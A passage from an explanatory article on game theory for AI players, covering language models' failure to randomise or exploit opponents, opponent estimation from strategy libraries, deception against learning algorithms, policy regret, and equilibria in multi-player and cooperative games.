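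The models could often calculate the equilibrium. All 48 replies that Foster sampled from three of them worked out the right probabilities but then argued for a single action. When Foster told the models which probabilities to use, giving them a random-number generator cut their average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game itself, the models decided whether to use the generator, and Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at the higher values of *k*.

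To estimate how much an opponent could gain from these habits, Foster found the best reply to half of each model's answers and tested it on the other half. Even with the generator available, this reply gave an opponent about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was not clearly above zero. None of the six is its developer's strongest model, so these figures may overstate what an opponent could gain against the strongest ones.

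A language model can also fail to exploit its opponents. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for where this failure arises in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of experiments, each model repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained probes, which are simple linear predictors, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's internal state just before it acted.

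The first weakness was in how the models turned observations into beliefs about the opponent. The probes were more accurate than the estimates the models gave when asked, so the models' answers left out information that was present inside them. The internal estimates also got worse at following new evidence. In a version with two possible opponent types, changes in these estimates at first matched Bayes' rule fairly well, but by round ten the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value and the changes had become too small.

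The second weakness was in how the model acted on its beliefs. A best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between the payoff from random choice and the best possible payoff, and best responding to the probe's estimate would have closed nearly all of the rest. Part of the problem was a preference for the action labelled A, even when B was better.

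Newer models narrow both gaps. If GPT-5.4 mini had played the best response to its own stated estimate, it would have earned more in only 8.5% of two-action games but 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, mostly lost the preference for one letter, and their updating got worse more slowly.

In the hide-and-seek experiment, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had more trouble inferring its opponent's beliefs than using them. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A fixed opponent's strategy is visible in how often it plays each action, while the hide-and-seek player had to work out what its opponent expected.

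Play may move closer to equilibrium in the long run. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents who update their forecasts by Bayes' rule, and whose play approaches a best response to those forecasts, eventually come close to an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. Sobotka and colleagues found weaknesses in both abilities. Even where the proof applies, an opponent may profit for many rounds before play nears equilibrium.

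### Opponents from a separate population

StratFormer's 12 test opponents were new, but the researchers made them the same way as the 50 training opponents, so their styles were familiar. Liu and colleagues tested simplex-NeuPL, their single network for every prior, against opponents a little further from its training population. They trained two populations separately on running-with-scissors, a game of collecting items on a grid, and had the network from one population play against the policies of the other.

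The two populations began with the same policy. Each soon developed specialists in rock, paper and scissors that resembled those in the other population. Later policies had less clear counterparts because small differences in training accumulated.

The network can represent an opponent outside its population only as a combination of the policies it knows. To see whether it chose sensible ones, Liu and colleagues first measured how differently each pair of policies acted in the same situations. During play, they averaged the opponent's differences from the known policies, weighted by the probabilities the network inferred. For example, an unfamiliar opponent might differ by 0.1 from a known rock collector, and by 0.5 and 0.6 from two other policies. With equal probabilities, the average difference is 0.4. If the network puts 80% on the rock collector and 10% on each of the others, the average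 drops to 0.19.

The average did fall early in the episodes, so the network was treating unfamiliar opponents as the known policies they most resembled. The inference weakened late in long episodes. Liu and colleagues link this to the small number of episodes that lasted that long, since most had already ended with one player tagging the other. They did not test the cause, but having so few long episodes would limit the network's training on late play and make the average noisy.

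This measures resemblance rather than payoff, and two policies that act alike most of the time can still require different responses at the decisive moment. The test was also fairly easy, since both populations came from the same method and the same first policy. Hand-written opponents can be much less familiar. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, networks' winnings fell by over 40% against bots that were missing from training.

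### Estimating an opponent from a library

A population covers more opponents if the player can combine its policies. In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) consider an opponent who draws a strategy from a known library with fixed probabilities before each game and keeps it until the game ends. Someone who plays an equilibrium mixture over a known population does this.

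The usual Bayesian method assumes that the opponent uses the same library strategy in every game, so it can settle on a single strategy when only a mixture fits, as in Ganzfried's example. The same can happen with the earlier policies A and B. A plays rock 80% of the time and B plays it 20% of the time, and both otherwise play scissors. Suppose each game is a single round of rock-paper-scissors and the opponent draws A in three quarters of games and B in the rest, so it plays rock 65% of the time overall.

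If the player starts with even odds, seeing 13 rocks and 7 scissors raises the odds on A to 4,096 to 1. The player then expects rock 80% of the time and plays paper, which earns 0.30 per game against the real opponent, while rock would earn 0.35.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate the probabilities of the mixture instead:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all the library strategies.
2. For each recorded game, use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each strategy is to have produced it.
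3. Average the results over all the games, and use them as the new probabilities.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probabilities settle.

In the example, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.59, 0.65 and then 0.68, approaching the correct value of 0.75. The player then expects rock 65% of the time and correctly plays rock.

Some differences between opponents never appear in the records. Nguyen and colleagues call two strategies *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probability to everything the player could see, whatever the player does. For example, a negotiator may be equally likely to prefer hats or balls and never reveal which. Under one strategy, the negotiator accepts a single offer only when they prefer hats, and under another, only when they prefer balls. The player sees half of its offers accepted under either strategy.

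Two opponents are equivalent if the player's observations have the same probabilities against both, whichever policy the player uses. Confusing equivalent opponents does not hurt the player. It always sees its own payoff, so each of its policies earns the same on average against both, and both have the same best responses. Guo's two poker opponents, who fold equally often but with different cards, are not equivalent, because showdowns can reveal the difference. Since equivalence covers every policy the player could use, the estimate is guaranteed to become equivalent to the real opponent only if the player keeps exploring.

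Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in Leduc poker and a negotiation game. They measured regret against a best response to the opponent's true strategy, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 matches a player who assumes the opponent chooses actions uniformly at random. When a library mixture could represent the opponent, regret fell below 0.01 once there were as many recorded games as situations in which the opponent had to act (468 in Leduc). The single-strategy Bayesian method learned even faster when the opponent used one library strategy, but its regret stayed between 0.07 and 0.15 against mixtures.

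Against opponents that no mixture in the library could represent, both methods did about as badly as assuming random play, or worse, however many games they had. This was a harsh test because these opponents had randomly drawn action probabilities in every situation, and so had no recognisable style. A real opponent with a slightly unfamiliar style would probably be easier.

For such cases, Nguyen and colleagues offer a second method that needs no library. It estimates the opponent's probabilities separately for each situation that could have occurred in the recorded games, and keeps a default guess for the rest. Where the opponent's cards are hidden, it weights each possible hand by its likelihood. With 100 recorded games per situation, or 46,800 in Leduc, regret fell to 0.058. The method was about as accurate as Ganzfried's earlier one, which estimates every situation in the game. It fitted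 its estimates 32 to 269 times faster on average, depending on which player moved first.

A player rarely has that many records before it must act. When the methods learned during 4,680 hands of Leduc, the library method's regret fell below 0.01 within 110 hands against opponents it could represent. Against opponents the library could not represent, the library-free method's regret averaged 0.49. Making the library-free method play at random in a tenth of its decisions met the condition for the guarantee but raised its regret to 1.4, so the exploration lost more than it gained in a match of that length. The tests did not include equilibrium play, so an equilibrium strategy's regret against the same opponents could have been higher or lower than 0.49.

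### Weaknesses that exist only in the model

A default guess about situations missing from the records can lead a player to try to exploit errors the opponent doesn't make. Wu, Tang and colleagues, in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (2023), call these supposed errors "fake weaknesses" and illustrate them with a race through a maze. The player can head for a prize of 1, 16 or 256, and the larger prizes are further away. The opponent can head for 4 or 64. The first to reach any prize wins it, and the other loses the same amount.

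The opponent watches where the player is going. If the player heads for 256, the opponent gets to 64 first, and if the player heads for 16, it gets to 4 first. Otherwise it stays where it is. In all the recorded games the player headed for 256, so a model fitted to them predicts that the opponent always goes for 64. The best response to this model is to take the 16, which earns 16 in training. Against the real opponent it loses 4, when the most the player can win is 1.

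Wu and colleagues avoid the trap by training the player against a model that must stay close to the recorded moves but can otherwise harm the player as much as possible. The player then takes the 1. In a second version, the records show the opponent heading for 64 even when the player goes for 16, and a player trained the same way takes the 16.

Responding to a fitted model of the opponent is riskiest when few games have been recorded. In a game where the player had to avoid three pursuers, a response to a model fitted to ten recorded games scored −29.8, while ignoring the records scored −17.6 and the cautious method scored −16.7. A player trained directly against the real pursuers scored −16.0. Even with 100 games recorded against a well-trained player, the response to the fitted model did slightly worse than ignoring the records.

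### Settling the question for a given deployment

These results suggest measuring both conditions separately, with a sample of the opponents the player will actually meet. The sample should be large enough to set some opponents aside, and it should record who played each game. Three comparisons with equilibrium play would then show what limits the gain:

1. A policy trained against one particular opponent, with as much practice as it needs, shows whether that opponent's errors are worth exploiting at all.
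2. An adaptive policy trained on the whole sample, and tested on the same opponents without being told which it faces, shows how much of that gain it can obtain while still identifying them.
3. An adaptive policy trained on part of the sample and tested on the rest shows how well it copes with newcomers.

If the first gain is small, the player may as well keep to the equilibrium mixture. If only the third is small, the population needs more variety. The opponents set aside should come from different sources, such as other developers or other groups of people, because new versions of familiar styles make the third test too easy.

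The final comparison has to use live games, because records of equilibrium play can't show how opponents act in situations that only the adaptive policy would create, which is how the player in the maze went wrong. A player could choose between the two policies at random before each game and compare their average payoffs. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, about 800 games with each policy are enough for a difference of 0.1 to be at least two standard errors.

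The answer also depends on how common each kind of opponent is. StratFormer lost 0.050 per hand to an equilibrium player and gained an average of 0.106 per hand from the 12 others, so it would come out ahead if more than about 32% of its opponents were like those 12 and the rest played equilibrium. Without the strong over-raiser, that threshold would be 55%.

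## Opponents that adapt or deceive in return

An adaptive policy uses the opponent's behaviour as evidence, so an opponent who knows this can act deceptively to mislead it. Defenders of equilibrium play emphasise this objection most, because a player whose probabilities never change can't be misled in this way. How much an adaptive player can lose depends on how it learns, how long the match lasts and whether the game is zero-sum.

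### The feint

In the earlier scouting model, the opponent couldn't influence the signal of its move. Here, the opponent chooses which move to show before playing. An honest opponent that shows rock plays rock. Others feint by showing rock and then playing scissors, which beats the paper they expect in reply.

A player who always counters the move it sees earns 1 against an honest opponent and −1 against one that feints. If a fraction *f* of opponents feint, this player averages (1 − *f*) − *f* = 1 − 2*f*. A more suspicious player could copy the move it sees, which ties with honest opponents and beats those that feint, for an average of *f*.

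| Fraction who feint | Counter the move shown | Copy the move shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

An opponent who shows rock never plays paper, so a player who knows *f* can always earn at least 1/3. The signal is therefore still useful despite this kind of feint.

An opponent who optimises would remove this weakness too. If feints carry no penalty, it can play each move with probability 1/3 whatever it signals, so every player averages 0 against it. A player who ignores the signals and does the same also guarantees an average of 0, so 0 is the value of the game. An optimal opponent's signals carry no information about its move, because if one made some moves more likely than others, the player could exploit that signal, randomise after the rest and average more than 0.

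The signal keeps some value if the opponent loses something by feinting. In running-with-scissors, for example, an opponent who collects rocks as a feint fills part of its inventory with items it doesn't want. Suppose each feint transfers *c* points from the opponent to the player, with *c* no more than 1. An opponent who moves at random feints two thirds of the time, and the value of the game rises to 2*c*/3. The player can guarantee this by countering the signal with probability (1 + *c*)/3, copying it with probability 1/3 and playing the remaining move otherwise.

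### Deceiving a learner over many rounds

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study deception like that of a pool shark who plays badly until the victim agrees to play for money. The victims they study are learners who choose their moves according to how often the deceiver has played each action. They define the *deception bonus* as how much higher the deceiver's payoff is from the best sequence of actions than from the best mixture it could announce in advance and keep to.

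In one of their games, the deceiver picks one of two actions, winning a point if the learner picks the other and losing one if the learner matches it. The learner also has a third option that is worth almost nothing to either side. The learner always picks whichever option would have earned it the most so far, a rule called follow-the-leader. A deceiver who alternates between its two actions wins a point about every second round, while the best announced mixture averages 0.

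Follow-the-leader is easy to exploit because it never randomises. Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an adversary can make any deterministic learner incur an average regret of at least half a point per round. The average regret of a *no-regret* learner, such as Hedge, shrinks towards zero over a long match whatever the opponent does.

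Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that in a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can average more than the value of the game against a no-regret learner in the long run. The earlier guarantee for Hedge is a special case.

Real matches are finite, so an opponent can win something before the averages settle. Suppose Hedge plays rock-paper-scissors with the learning rate recommended earlier, and the opponent repeats the cycle rock, scissors, paper. After rock, Hedge favours paper, so the opponent plays scissors. Hedge then favours rock, so the opponent plays paper. Hedge's scores for the three moves are now level, and the cycle restarts.

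| Rounds | Opponent's expected winnings from the cycle | Per round | Most that any opponent could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.050 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 0.016 | 46.9 |

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) prove in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that similar gains are possible in many zero-sum games. The gain grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of rounds, so a learner who reacts quickly gives a well-informed opponent more to exploit.

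An equilibrium player would break even against both the cycle and an opponent who always plays rock. Hedge wins about 92 points in 100 rounds from the opponent who always plays rock. If some opponents always play rock and the rest use the cycle, Hedge does better than equilibrium play when more than about 5% of them always play rock. If the rest could win the maximum of 14.8 points, that share would have to exceed about 14%.

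An adaptive opponent can also avoid being exploited by switching to its own equilibrium strategy, so a player who leaves equilibrium play to exploit it may gain nothing (*Best of Both Worlds*, 2025). *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) notes more generally that if a player commits to any algorithm for a repeated zero-sum game, an opponent who knows the algorithm and responds as well as possible can hold the player to the game's value on average. Any winnings an adaptive policy makes above that value therefore come from the opponent's mistakes.

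### Larger gains outside zero-sum games

When one side's gain isn't the other's loss, an opponent can sometimes win extra points from a no-regret learner indefinitely. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, where each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's, and δ is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, δ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
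| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An opponent that had to announce a fixed mixture and let the learner choose its best reply could average no more than 0. This maximum is the *Stackelberg value*, and in a zero-sum game it equals the ordinary value.

Over 1,000 rounds, the opponent can instead play Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. Many no-regret learners, including Hedge, mostly play the action with the highest total score so far, which is Left during the first half. After the switch, Left loses a point per round and soon falls behind Right, whose score is 0. Middle is now the best reply, but it starts the second half at −500 and catches up with Right only at the end. Such a learner therefore plays Right for most of the second half, and the opponent finishes with about 1,000 points.

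The learner has almost no regret, because no single action would have done much better over the whole match. But it would have gained about 500 points by playing Middle in the rounds where it played Right. *Swap regret* measures this loss by comparing each action with the best replacement in the rounds where the learner used that action. Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret in effect starts a new record when it moves to Right, so Middle becomes attractive almost immediately.

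Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough. Hartline adds that this protection can take a long time to take effect, and that games with several moves or private information need a stronger condition.

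*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an opponent facing several learners may still gain by changing its play over time, even if every learner has low swap regret. The paper gives algorithms that prevent this when all the learners cooperate, but the algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round.

### Policy regret

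Ordinary regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different play. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret*, which allows for these reactions. Let *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>) be the payoff in round *t* after the player has made the moves in brackets. If the player's actual moves are *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the two measures are:

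- **Ordinary regret:** max<sub>*y*</sub> E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *y*)] − E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*t*</sub>)]
- **Policy regret:** max<sub>*y*</sub> E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*y*, …, *y*)] − E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

Suppose a player always plays rock for 100 rounds against the watcher, who plays whatever beats the player's last move. The player loses the last 99 rounds to paper. Scissors would have beaten paper in all 99, so the player's ordinary regret is 198. But if the player had always played scissors, the watcher would have answered with rock and won the same 99 rounds, so the player's policy regret is 0.

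A player can also lower its ordinary regret without playing well. Arora and colleagues describe a player who finds an action that provokes the opponent into a response against which every action does equally badly. If the player keeps repeating that action, it has low regret despite high losses.

They prove that no player can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Their argument can be adapted to rock-paper-scissors. Any player must make at least one of the three opening moves with probability at least 1/3. Suppose that move is rock. The opponent opens at random. If the player opened with rock, the opponent keeps randomising for the rest of the match. Otherwise, it plays rock in every later round. A player who always played paper would win every round after the first, but the actual player opens with rock in at least a third of matches and then only breaks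 even on average. Its policy regret over *T* rounds is therefore at least (*T* − 1)/3.

This doesn't favour equilibrium play, because an equilibrium player averages 0 against the same opponent and so has a policy regret of *T* − 1. The theorem shows that a player can lose an opportunity through one innocent move, not that adapting lowers its payoff below the value of the game.

Low policy regret is possible if the opponent reacts only to the player's last *m* moves. Arora and colleagues' method repeats each chosen move for a block of rounds, then treats the block's average payoff as the payoff of a single round. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the opponent reacts only to the current move, so the rest of the block shows what repeating that move would earn. If a method's ordinary regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*, blocks of about *T*<sup>1/3</sup> rounds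 give a policy regret that grows with *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Leaving constants aside, a 1,000-round match would have 100 blocks of ten rounds.

The average policy regret then falls to zero, but only in comparison with repeating one move. Against the watcher, this player loses at least nine rounds in every full block and still meets the guarantee, because any repeated move would lose too. Cycling from rock to scissors to paper would win every round after the first. A stronger guarantee would compare the player with every possible sequence of moves, but *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) shows that in some games no method can efficiently keep policy regret low by that standard, even against opponents with short memories.

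### Comparing a player with other adaptive policies

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, extend the comparison to policies that respond to the history of play and may change during the match, and call the resulting measure *repeated policy regret*. They prove that a player can guarantee low average regret by this measure only if the policies in the comparison don't change too quickly and neither those policies nor the opponents remember the past perfectly.

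Limiting players' memory to the last few rounds doesn't stop earlier events from affecting play, because players can carry information forward in their own moves. An opponent that remembers only one round can punish a player for the rest of the match by switching to a particular move and repeating it whenever it sees that it played that move last round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of earlier events fades exponentially. If two histories agree on the last *L* rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − γ<sup>*L*+1</sup> times its probability after the other, where γ is below 1.

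They give three algorithms. One assumes access to a solver for a difficult optimisation problem. Another needs less computation because it considers changing the player's policy in only one round at a time, but its guarantee for two players requires γ to be at most 1/8. Under that limit, an opponent who plays rock 35% of the time after one history must play it between about 31% and 40% of the time after any other, which rules out the watcher and most useful forms of deception.

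The third algorithm allows stronger reactions if the opponents' rules change slowly over the match and every player keeps some minimum probability on every action. For a given total amount of change in the rules, halving the average regret requires up to 16 times as many rounds. So learning against responsive opponents is possible in principle, but these results offer little protection in a short match against someone who intends to deceive.

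### When practice teaches the opponent

After a player finds a good strategy, the opponent may learn to beat it. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who tries strategies in practice games, decides when to stop, and then either selects one for the next game or abstains. The practice results don't count. The selected strategy must meet a target probability of winning the next game, after the opponent has learned from all the practice games.

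A simple game illustrates the problem. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two. If the player also takes two, the opponent faces four stones and should take one. The player wins only if the opponent makes a mistake there, and the opponent becomes less likely to make that mistake each time it reaches the position.

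Suppose that the opponent's chance of making a mistake starts at 80% and falls by 1% of its current value after every game. After 29 games, the player expects to have won about 70% of them, but its chance of winning the next one is just under 60%. If the target is 60%, the player's record is still well above it even though the strategy no longer meets it.

No rule that decides when to stop from the results alone can solve this problem. An opponent who sees the same results can tell when the player will stop and correct the mistake just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that the stopping time must depend on private randomness. Randomising only the final choice between selecting and abstaining isn't enough.

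If the player accepts a 5% risk of a wrong selection, its chance of selecting after any particular number of games can't exceed 5%. To select with probability 95%, it therefore needs at least 19 possible stopping points. Lyu and Xu's method draws a secret threshold between 0 and 1 before testing a strategy. A score rises in small steps as evidence builds that the strategy beats the target, and the player selects the strategy when the score reaches the threshold.

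The required number of practice games is proportional to

*q*(1 − *q*) / (ε Δ²),

where *q* is the target, Δ is how far the strategy starts above it, and ε is the accepted risk. Reducing the risk from 5% to 1% therefore takes five times as much practice. This holds even if the opponent happens never to change, because the player can't know that in advance. A player who only had to guard against unchanging opponents would need about one and a half times as much. The strategy's advantage must also last long enough for the player to finish the tests.

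When a simulated strategy fell below the target only after 100,000 wins, the method selected correctly in 97.1% of runs, compared with 53.3% for a standard statistical test. Opponents that adapt faster leave the method much less time to choose. Lyu and Xu also used records of 21 people playing rock-paper-scissors against a bot that learns how players change their moves. They restarted each match from round 100 and let the method choose the player's moves. With a target of 55% and up to 80 more rounds, it selected a strategy that still met the target in 8.8% of replays. With up to 200 more rounds, this fell to 1.6%, because the longer initial tests gave the bot more time to learn.

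The guarantee assumes that a weakness the opponent has corrected doesn't return while the player keeps using the same strategy. An opponent that deliberately brings weaknesses back, as a pool shark might, can violate this assumption.

### Training against learners and falling back

Supporters of adaptive play can reply that deception is a pattern of behaviour, so a policy can learn to expect it. If the training opponents include learners and deceivers in the right proportions, the Bayesian argument for updating still holds. An opponent who always shows rock and plays scissors is as predictable as an honest one, and a policy that has trained against both can identify the deceiver after one round and win the rest.

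PSRO can generate some of these opponents automatically. In running-with-scissors, it produced a policy that watched its opponent and then another that deceived the watcher. Researchers can also train a policy against opponents that run a learning algorithm, so that it learns how its moves affect their later play. In games with shared interests, researchers use this influence to encourage cooperation. But a policy is prepared only for the deceptions it encounters in training, and an opponent who knows the finished policy can look for others.

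A second defence is for the agent to stop relying on its model of the opponent when the model's predictions fail. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) considers players who reason to a limited depth about what others believe. A player can't correctly model an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does, but it can notice that the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any of its models. The paper's agent then switches to a defensive policy that doesn't rely on its beliefs.

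They tested this in a repeated bargaining game and in a zero-sum game where only one player knew which of two payoff tables applied. In both games, the defence reduced the gains of an opponent that reasoned more deeply. They acknowledge that an even more sophisticated opponent could learn to manipulate the defence, though with less freedom.

Keeping a running total of the score can give a firmer guarantee. In the feint game, suppose the player counters every signal until it is five points behind overall, then ignores signals and randomises for the rest of the match. Its expected loss is at most five points against any opponent, however long the match lasts. The limit holds even against a pool shark who first gives away 20 points, because the shark has to win those back before it can get ahead.

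The rule rarely interferes with profitable play. If an opponent feints at random in a fifth of rounds, the player averages 0.6 points per round by countering, and the probability that it ever falls five points behind is (0.2/0.8)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.1%. However, a player that resumes countering after a quiet period and restarts its count can lose five points each time. In poker, a run of bad cards could trigger the rule against an honest opponent, which is one reason Ganzfried and Sandholm's method tracks expected payoffs.

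Limits on exploitability, such as Guo's, don't depend on detecting deception. Li and Huang's limit, for example, kept their program's losses to the decoy close to zero.

### Testing the defences

A convincing test would start with a finished adaptive policy and train new opponents to deceive it. These opponents should practise against copies of the policy, including its fallback rule, and train to maximise their total winnings over the match, so that any points they give away as bait count against them.

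Access to copies matters because a capable deceiver may not have time to learn during a single match. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the best strategy to commit to against some no-regret learners grows exponentially with the number of actions. An attacker's failure over 1,000 live rounds may therefore be weak evidence of how an attacker that prepared in advance would perform.

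Researchers should repeat the attack with larger training budgets and longer matches, and run the same attacks against an equilibrium policy. They should also measure how much the adaptive policy still wins from ordinary opponents, and how often those opponents trigger the fallback by accident. The defence works if the attackers' winnings level off at an acceptable amount and the adaptive policy keeps most of its advantage over equilibrium play.

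Even then, a failed attack wouldn't prove that the policy is safe. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating the best deceptive payoff against follow-the-leader in zero-sum games is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every such game unless P = NP. A search may therefore miss a damaging deception even when the learner's rule is simple and public. If a large loss would be unacceptable, the player still needs a limit on losses that holds whichever deception the opponent uses.

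## Games with more than two players or with shared interests

The minimax guarantee holds in a two-player zero-sum game because an opponent can lower the player's payoff only by raising its own, and it cannot do that at equilibrium. With more players, or with partly shared interests, another player can cause a large loss without gaining anything. An equilibrium policy then earns its expected payoff only if the others play their parts in the same equilibrium.

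### When the others play differently

In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and gets an average payoff of −0.1. If the second driver always goes straight instead, the first driver's average falls to −1.9, while the second driver's stays at −0.1. The second driver could do this without malice or error, because its own average is the same either way.

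Chicken has two more equilibria, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight, crash and lose 10 each. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, combining the players' policies from different equilibria always gives an equilibrium.

A *maximin* policy needs no such agreement. It maximises the player's worst-case payoff, as equilibrium policies do in two-player zero-sum games. In Chicken, the maximin policy is to always swerve, which limits the player's loss to 1.

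Maximin players can do better than equilibrium players. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) constructs a game with two equilibria in which players who each pick one at random average 1.75, because they often pick different ones. Each could have guaranteed 2 by playing maximin. In another game in the paper, which has only one equilibrium, two maximin players average 6.125 each, while two equilibrium players average 5.75.

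But maximin assumes that the others will do as much harm as they can, even when this also hurts them. In Chicken, the maximin policy is to always swerve, which never wins a point, even against another driver who always swerves. Ganzfried compromises by assuming that the other player does as much harm as possible with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response. In Chicken, this leads to the mixed equilibrium policy when ε is below 0.1 and to maximin when it is above, because swerving is better than going straight if the other driver goes straight more than one time in ten. A player that has a model of its opponent can use the model in place of the worst case, which extends the restricted Nash response to general games.

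With a third player, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees its average payoff, even if the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and average 0. If two of them agree in advance to choose heads, the third loses an average of 1 per round while still playing its equilibrium policy. This can happen because equilibrium rules out gains only for a player who changes policy alone.

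Strong programs for games with many players sometimes rely on the other players' restraint. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra describes Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot send messages. When it played Germany, it built fleets that could not defend its border with France. France could have attacked but usually didn't, and the strategy worked very well.

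### A coordination game

Two players each choose left or right in every round, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In two of the equilibria, both players always choose left or both always choose right, and each earns 1 per round. In a third, both choose at random and earn 0.5 on average. Choosing at random is also the maximin policy, so it guarantees an average of 0.5 against any partner, but that is half of what each player could earn.

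Suppose the partner follows a fixed convention, either always choosing left or always choosing right, and the player doesn't know which. A player who copies the partner's last move expects 0.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Over ten rounds that is 9.5, compared with 5 for the mixed equilibrium policy. The partner has no reason to mislead the player, because it also earns more when they match.

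If both players copy each other's last move and their first moves differ, they swap moves every round and never match. A better rule is to repeat a move that matched and choose again at random after one that didn't. Two players who follow this rule mismatch about once on average, so they match in about 9 of ten rounds.

The rule is also an equilibrium policy of the repeated game. After a match, the partner will repeat its move, so the best reply is to repeat too. After a mismatch, the partner's next move is random, so neither choice is better.

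### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Long matches can also make cooperation an equilibrium when each player is tempted to cheat. Weis and colleagues use these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. The result is the same over repeated rounds if both players know which round is last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first.

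Now suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates expects a total of 1/(1 − δ), while one who always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Always cooperating is therefore at least as good if δ is at least 1/2. Defecting once and then cooperating again gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round, which gives the same threshold.

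Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.99, a match lasts 100 rounds on average and each player expects 100 points. This equilibrium holds only because both policies respond to what the other player does. If either player cooperated unconditionally, the other would do better by defecting.

Always defecting is still an equilibrium too. With a population of just these two policies and δ = 0.99, the row player's payoffs are:

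| | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | −1 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 |

This matrix has three equilibria. Both players can use tit-for-tat and earn 100, or both can defect and earn 0. In the third, each uses tit-for-tat with probability 1/99 and earns about 0.02. An exact solver could return any of them, so "play the equilibrium mixture" doesn't specify which one to play.

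### How population methods choose

The choice of equilibrium also affects which policies PSRO trains next. If the solver puts all the weight on defection, the best response is to defect as well, so PSRO adds no new policy and stops. If it gives the two policies equal weight, tit-for-tat earns 49.5 against the mixture and defection earns 1, so training favours conditional cooperation.

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 solvers for this step. Some look for a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal recommends a move to each player and no player gains by disobeying. A traffic light does this for Chicken by telling one driver to go and the other to stop. If each driver gets the green light half the time, both average a payoff of 0 and they never crash.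 In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation, which allows more outcomes.

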